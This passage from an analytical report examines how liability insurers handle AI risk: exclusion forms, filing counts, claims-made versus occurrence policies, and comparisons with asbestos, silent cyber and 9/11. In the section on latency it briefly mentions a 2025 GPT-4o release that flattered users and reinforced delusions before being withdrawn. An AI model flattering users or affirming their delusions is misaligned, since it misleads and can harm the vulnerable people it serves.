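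Courts may not apply the words so literally, judging by their treatment of the pollution exclusion, which also used "arising out of". In 1990 a furnace in an Illinois office building leaked carbon monoxide, and six workers who fell ill sued the owners. The insurer agreed to defend the owners while reserving the right to contest cover, then asked a court to declare that it owed them nothing. Its policy excluded pollution and defined a pollutant as any "irritant or contaminant", including fumes. In *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997), Justice McMorrow accepted that the wording was specific but found its literal reach far too broad. The Illinois Supreme Court limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, and the owners kept their cover. A Maryland court had ruled for the insurer on similar facts.

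The Illinois court relied partly on the exclusion's drafting history. When New Jersey's regulators reviewed the exclusion in 1985, they worried that it would remove cover for many liabilities unrelated to the environment, and insurers tried to reassure them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of "Absolutes"* (2018). Courts could likewise rely on what insurers tell regulators about AI exclusions today.

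*Koloms* would help some policyholders more than others. The builder relied on a chatbot for the calculation that failed, so a court would have little reason to think the exclusion was meant for something else. If an employee had only used AI to write the email arranging the delivery, applying the exclusion literally would seem as strange as calling a furnace leak pollution.

### Broader exclusions from individual insurers

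W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, wrote its own exclusion for any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It isn't limited to generative AI, so it would plainly include the vision system. It could also apply if the builder had not used AI but one of its suppliers had. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with the public wording of policies and exclusions. They classed 39 as excluded by a Berkley form for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability, but only three as excluded by the ISO endorsements. However, they deliberately read ISO's wording narrowly and expected it to exclude more in practice.

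AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims from it were likely to increase. By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had also filed for either the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

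### How often insurers use the exclusions

A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. Before the ISO forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo, a company that sells AI liability cover, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately. But in June 2026, Insurance Insider reported that its sources seldom saw the exclusions in use, partly because insurers competing for liability business did not want to offer less cover than their rivals.

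Insurers kept filing AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, searched state records up to the end of July and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes reported the count in August. In September the headline of another article by Rosanes gave it as "thousands of CGL policies". The count does not support that, because it covers state-level records rather than policies. One insurer filing one form across the country could account for about fifty records, and one record could apply to thousands of policies or none. The count may also miss surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally don't have to file their wording with states.

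Later reports are mixed. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that most insurers were still silent on AI. In October, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and said that there had been very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through CGL and professional policies. Lyons wrote in December that the silence was ending, though the ISO forms remain optional.

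The exclusions are probably more common than they were in June, but nobody seems to have published a count of the policies that contain them. A lawyer cited in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said their use might not become clear until customers renewed their policies. Many businesses renew in January, so the first months of 2027 should provide better evidence.

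### The London market and affirmative cover

The London market has moved more slowly towards exclusions. In June 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts model wording for Lloyd's underwriters, had not written an AI exclusion because the market had not asked for one. Its head of technical underwriting told Insurance Insider that the appetite for wording that spelled out AI cover was growing. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers were adding such wording to their main commercial policies by October, while American insurers still concentrated on exclusions.

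Affirmative cover, which names a risk and states that the policy insures it, is also available in separate AI policies. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold one called aiSure since 2018. It backs an AI vendor's guarantee to its customers about how well a model will perform. Testudo began selling policies in January 2026 to businesses that use other companies' generative AI. These policies cover bodily injury caused by relying on AI output, so one could have paid the delivery driver. They are claims-made, which protects Testudo's backers from the long tail of an occurrence policy.

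### Injuries under policies sold before 2026

The ISO endorsements do not affect coverage for injuries that happened while earlier occurrence policies were in force. If the delivery driver sues in 2027, the builder can claim on the CGL policy that was in force in March 2025, even if every policy since January 2026 has included CG 40 47.

Which policy applies depends on when the injury happens, not when someone used AI. If the builder had asked the chatbot in 2025 but the platform had collapsed in 2027, the claim would fall under the 2027 policy, and CG 40 47 could leave the builder without cover.

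Slow injuries could involve policies from both periods. Suppose a manufacturer uses generative AI to design a power tool, and its vibration gradually damages users' nerves from 2024 to 2027. Under the continuous trigger, the 2024 and 2025 policies would apply even if the 2026 and 2027 policies excluded AI. The older insurers might then have to pay for all four years, as in *Vanderbilt*. But they could argue that the manufacturer chose to go without AI cover, since companies such as Testudo were selling it in 2026. Vanderbilt's insurers lacked that argument for most of the period after 1986. If a court accepted it, the manufacturer could have to pay for 2026 and 2027 itself.

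Professional, cyber and directors' policies are usually claims-made, so exclusions work faster in them. Once an insurer adds one at renewal, the customer generally loses cover even for new claims about old mistakes, unless it had already reported the problem or bought extra time to report it. The long-lasting exposure is mostly in CGL policies, and it grows with every occurrence policy an insurer sells without an AI exclusion.

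## Where the comparison between asbestos and AI holds and fails

Insurers hold a growing number of commercial general liability (CGL) policies that neither price in AI risk nor exclude it. These resemble the policies they held before the asbestos suits, but few people in the industry seem to have made the comparison in public.

### Who compares AI with asbestos

In *AI Washing*, the podcaster Eugene le Roux calls exaggerated corporate claims about AI the new asbestos of reinsurance. If a company overstates what its AI can do, shareholders might sue its directors and customers might sue the company, so one falsehood could lead to claims on several kinds of policy. Insurers price those policies separately, and a reinsurer that backs them all could pay several times over.

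AI claims would only partly resemble asbestos claims. Asbestos claims spread across many years of the same kind of policy, while AI claims would spread across several kinds of policy at about the same time. In *From hype to liability*, Greenwood, of the insurer Beazley, compares AI washing (misleading claims about the use of AI) with greenwashing (misleading environmental claims), which has led to fines of up to billions of dollars.

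Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses asbestos to explain why insurers struggle to profit from long-tail risks, let alone reduce them. Insurers normally encourage care by charging careless customers more. If claims arrive thirty years later, the higher premium comes too late to change anyone's behaviour, and a deductible is useless if the customer no longer exists. Trout later discusses AI developers, but this passage is about long-tail risk in general and does not predict that AI claims will take as long.

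Robert Reville has spent much of his career looking for "the next asbestos", which casualty insurers have been asking about since the early 2000s, according to Insurance Day's *Modelling liability risk on a named peril basis*. He began at the research organisation RAND by searching scientific papers for early signs of it, then co-founded Praedicat, which sold the method to insurers. Reville's *Modelling the next asbestos* estimated that old policies contained $87bn of latent liability, but this was not an estimate for AI. In Carrier Management (2014), he expected the next wave of claims to come from chemicals that disrupt hormones. His later article *Casualty Named Peril* lists addictive software among emerging risks but does not compare AI to asbestos.

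Executives at Moody's, which bought Praedicat in 2024, prefer other precedents to asbestos. They argued in Carrier Management in November 2025 that if courts treat chatbots as products, AI developers could face the kind of litigation that reshaped the tobacco, pharmaceutical and social media industries.

Most of the industry compares AI to silent cyber rather than asbestos. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) says, "We did this with cyber." Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to help underwriters price AI, has warned that insurers could repeat their mistakes with ransomware (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026).

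### *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and its critics

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) also takes cyber as its main precedent and mentions toxic substances mostly as a contrast. It says that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The figure comes from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, and the paper gives no calculation for it.

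The figure is plausible, but it is little help in estimating how much insurers might lose. Few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and exclusions were still uncommon in the spring, so most of the exposure would have been silent whether the likely losses were small or large.

Several of the study's authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Four, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which maintains a standard for certifying AI agents. The study recommends that insurers reward customers for meeting such standards, and it discloses the conflict. Other authors work for Aon, the insurer QBE and Moody's, which sells risk models. Some are academics or employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout, as corresponding author, is presumed to endorse every claim.

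Critics could reply that such warnings are overblown and help to sell insurance, audits and models. Risk & Insurance came close to this view in July, when it described "a lot of noise" about AI liability as companies pitched new products, but it still told readers to check their general liability policies. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* says that AI "is not creating a new category of insured risk", though Chubb expects AI to make existing kinds of loss faster, larger and harder to attribute.

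The sceptics' best evidence is the small number of claims, which Marsh's chief executive pointed out in October. This suggests AI is not yet costing insurers much, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because liability claims take time to arrive and Insurance Insider reported in June that little data on AI losses in these lines had emerged. There are also commercial interests on both sides of the argument, since insurers competing to sell ordinary liability policies benefit from treating AI as nothing new.

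### Latency

Most known AI harms have come to light quickly. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake may find out within days. Businesses that merely use AI barely appeared in the data, although they hold most ordinary liability policies. This could mean that the risk is small, or that the claims have not been made yet.

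Trout and colleagues give a reason to expect short delays. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos for thirty-three years, whereas AI developers rebuild much of their technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to do damage. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and sometimes reinforced their delusions, then withdrew it about a week later.

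However, a patch stops new exposure without undoing harm that has already begun. Some failures are also hard to notice, because an AI agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers.

A long delay between an AI error and the harm it causes would not be enough to repeat the asbestos losses. If an engineer relies on a faulty AI calculation for a bridge in 2025 and the bridge collapses in 2045, the claim falls on the 2045 policy, whose insurer has had twenty years to raise the price or exclude AI. Asbestos was worse for insurers because the injuries began soon after exposure, under policies they had already sold, and stayed hidden.

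An AI-designed medicine or material could cause injuries that develop slowly, as asbestos did. A chatbot that fosters dependence in children could too, if the policy's definition of bodily injury includes the resulting illness. But nobody has yet documented a slow injury from AI on anything like the scale of asbestosis.

Social media is probably the closest existing example of slow harm from software. Moody's says it had followed the risk from addictive design for eight years, though recent verdicts may have seemed sudden. A court ruling on Meta's insurance, which Meta intends to appeal, could reduce what insurers owe for defending many of the California cases. Insurers might therefore pay much less than they did for asbestos, even if software harms people slowly and leads to mass litigation.

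### Policy form

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers' exposure to AI agents is concentrated in cyber, directors' and officers', technology errors and omissions, and commercial general liability (CGL) policies. All except CGL are usually claims-made, so an insurer that has charged too little can largely correct the mistake at the next renewal. Asbestos insurers could not do this with a policy sold in 1960.

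The comparison with asbestos fits commercial general liability (CGL) policies best. These policies matter more as AI moves into vehicles, buildings and factories, where its mistakes can injure people and damage property. The long-tail share of AI risk could therefore grow, even if most claims today are for financial losses.

Claims-made cover would leave more of that tail with customers. A company sued in 2035 over work it did in 2026 would need a 2035 policy that still covered the work. For products such as chemicals, Reville suggests a compromise in which a company buys claims-made cover for a named list of emerging risks, alongside an occurrence policy that excludes them. Insurers could try the same arrangement for AI, which would let them price the risk and limit how much of it they hold. Customers would have more certainty than under a policy that doesn't mention AI.

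### Changes in liability law

Judges increased what insurers owed for asbestos after the insurers had collected the premiums, first by holding manufacturers strictly liable and then by requiring insurers to pay under policies from many years. Trout concludes from the American liability insurance crisis of the 1970s and 1980s that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change slowly and predictably.

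The law on AI is still unsettled. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses *Garcia*, a case in which a court may treat the chatbot Character AI as a product. If it does, plaintiffs could argue for strict liability, as Borel did. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140 percent from 2024. They warn that one appeal ruling could raise the expected claims of thousands of policyholders at once.

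Developers have won cases too. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case over a false accusation of embezzlement in ChatGPT's output, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Insurance Insider suggests that courts are less likely to blame a developer that clearly disclosed its model's limitations.

Even a very harsh ruling on AI would affect fewer old policies than *Borel* did. When *Borel* was decided in 1973, manufacturers had been exposing workers to asbestos for decades. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so a 2027 ruling on injuries from chatbots would affect about five years of policies. Insurers lose some of this protection each year they sell occurrence cover without charging for AI risk.

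### Dependence on a few model providers

Asbestos losses built up across the market because many companies used the same mineral, and many companies now use the same few AI models. Trout and colleagues, citing a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of the market for business access to such models.

Elsewhere they describe this as a share of "deployments", which may not be the same. One bank might spend as much on AI as a thousand small firms, but an insurer that covers the small firms could face a thousand claims. One flaw also might not affect all of a provider's customers, because each provider runs several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another company.

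A simplified example shows why dependence on one model still worries insurers. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1m claim this year. The expected cost is $20m, and if the claims are independent, the total will usually fall between about $11m and $29m. Now suppose all the customers rely on one model, with a 1 percent chance of a failure that causes every one of them to claim $1m. The expected cost is still $20m, but the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $2bn.

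Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who co-wrote the study, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company. But they cannot price a failure in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

Asbestos claims came in over decades, so the losses were less sudden than in Kalinich's scenario. The people Insurance Insider interviewed expected AI losses to build up gradually too, without a single event like the NotPetya attack. If they are right, asbestos is a better guide than Kalinich's scenario to how quickly AI losses would arrive.

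### Competition and price

Trout notes a suggestion that underwriters may deliberately underprice long-tail policies to win business, leaving the losses to their successors. At Lloyd's, reinsurance to close passed the cost of past underpricing to new investors. Competition has also made today's insurers reluctant to exclude AI from their policies. Insurance Insider reports that liability policies from 2022 to 2025 are already costing insurers more than they expected, partly because investors are funding lawsuits. AI claims on those policies would increase the shortfall.

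Trout and colleagues see signs of complacency in two surveys. In one, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because a company that uses AI only to draft emails can manage its risk adequately without such a system. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that the underwriters may have chosen safer customers than average.

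A premium can also be high enough to cover AI risk even if the insurer didn't consider AI when setting it. A builder's premium, for example, already allows for human mistakes, so the insurer will gain if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Insurers of asbestos manufacturers could not expect a comparable saving.

AIUC's analysis of public data offers evidence for both sides. Each year from 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled and its index of usage grew about 4.5-fold. Over the two years, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent, but the total number roughly quadrupled. CGL premiums usually depend on a company's sales or payroll, so they would not automatically rise with its use of AI. AIUC says that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and that the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits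 over deaths in 2025.

### Prior knowledge

Doctors generally accepted the danger of asbestos by the mid-1930s, but insurers kept covering manufacturers for decades. Reville said in an interview with Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Taming the Casualty Industry*, that evidence of such risks appears in the scientific literature before the lawsuits begin, and that the lawsuits need this evidence to succeed.

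Warnings about AI are much easier to find than warnings about asbestos were. Anthropic told potential shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An insurer that does not exclude AI from its policies today could hardly claim later that it had no warning.

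Knowing that AI might cause harm is less useful than knowing that a particular dust scars the lungs. An underwriter in 1940 could have asked whether a factory used asbestos, but asking whether a business uses AI now separates very few customers from the rest and does little to identify which of them will injure someone. Reville told Carrier Management (2014) that most scientific hypotheses about new hazards never lead to successful litigation, so insurers should know about them without overreacting.

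Early warnings could still hurt developers in court. In *Product Liability and Safety*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) imagine a trial in which plaintiffs use a company's test results and early drafts of its safety language to argue that it "chose speed to market over safety". The court in *Borel* reasoned similarly when it held that manufacturers had ignored public science.

### The capital behind insurers

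An AI loss could not ruin investors the way Lloyd's ruined its Names, because limited-liability companies now supply most of the market's capital. Trout explains that regulators also intervene as an insurer's capital runs down, and can eventually take control of the insurer.

Limited liability protects investors, but it does not create more money for claims. If an insurer runs out of money, the unpaid part falls on its customers, the people they harmed or the government. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cope with an AI catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but would offer almost no cover for one above $50bn. Asbestos has cost American insurers around $100bn, but they have had decades to pay it.

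For the largest AI risks, the study suggests copying the American system for nuclear accidents. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500m, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn, and the government takes responsibility beyond that.

### Why a sudden catastrophe would resemble 2001

If attackers used a flaw in a popular AI model to shut down power grids for a week, the dates of the losses would be clear, and most claims would fall on policies in force at the time. Insurers would not need a trigger rule to divide the claims among thirty years of policies. They might instead argue about how many events had occurred, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

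Before 2001, insurers had covered terrorism without pricing it properly. After the September 11 attacks they rushed to exclude it, which left airlines and builders without the insurance their lenders required. Planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped until the federal government stepped in. Trout and colleagues put the total economic loss from the attacks at about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including $56bn from the direct loss of life and property. They blame most of the rest on fear, and think the withdrawal of insurance made it worse.

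One analysis estimates that an AI disaster with about $100bn in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. The estimate relies on earlier scenarios for cyber catastrophes, so it is closer to an illustration than a forecast. The analysis also treats terrorism as an imperfect comparison, because the US economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. A disaster that destroyed confidence in the technology could reduce the value of insurers' investments just as the claims arrived.

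Exclusions would work much better against this kind of loss than against a slow injury, because an insurer whose exclusion is in force on the day of a sudden catastrophe can avoid most of the loss.
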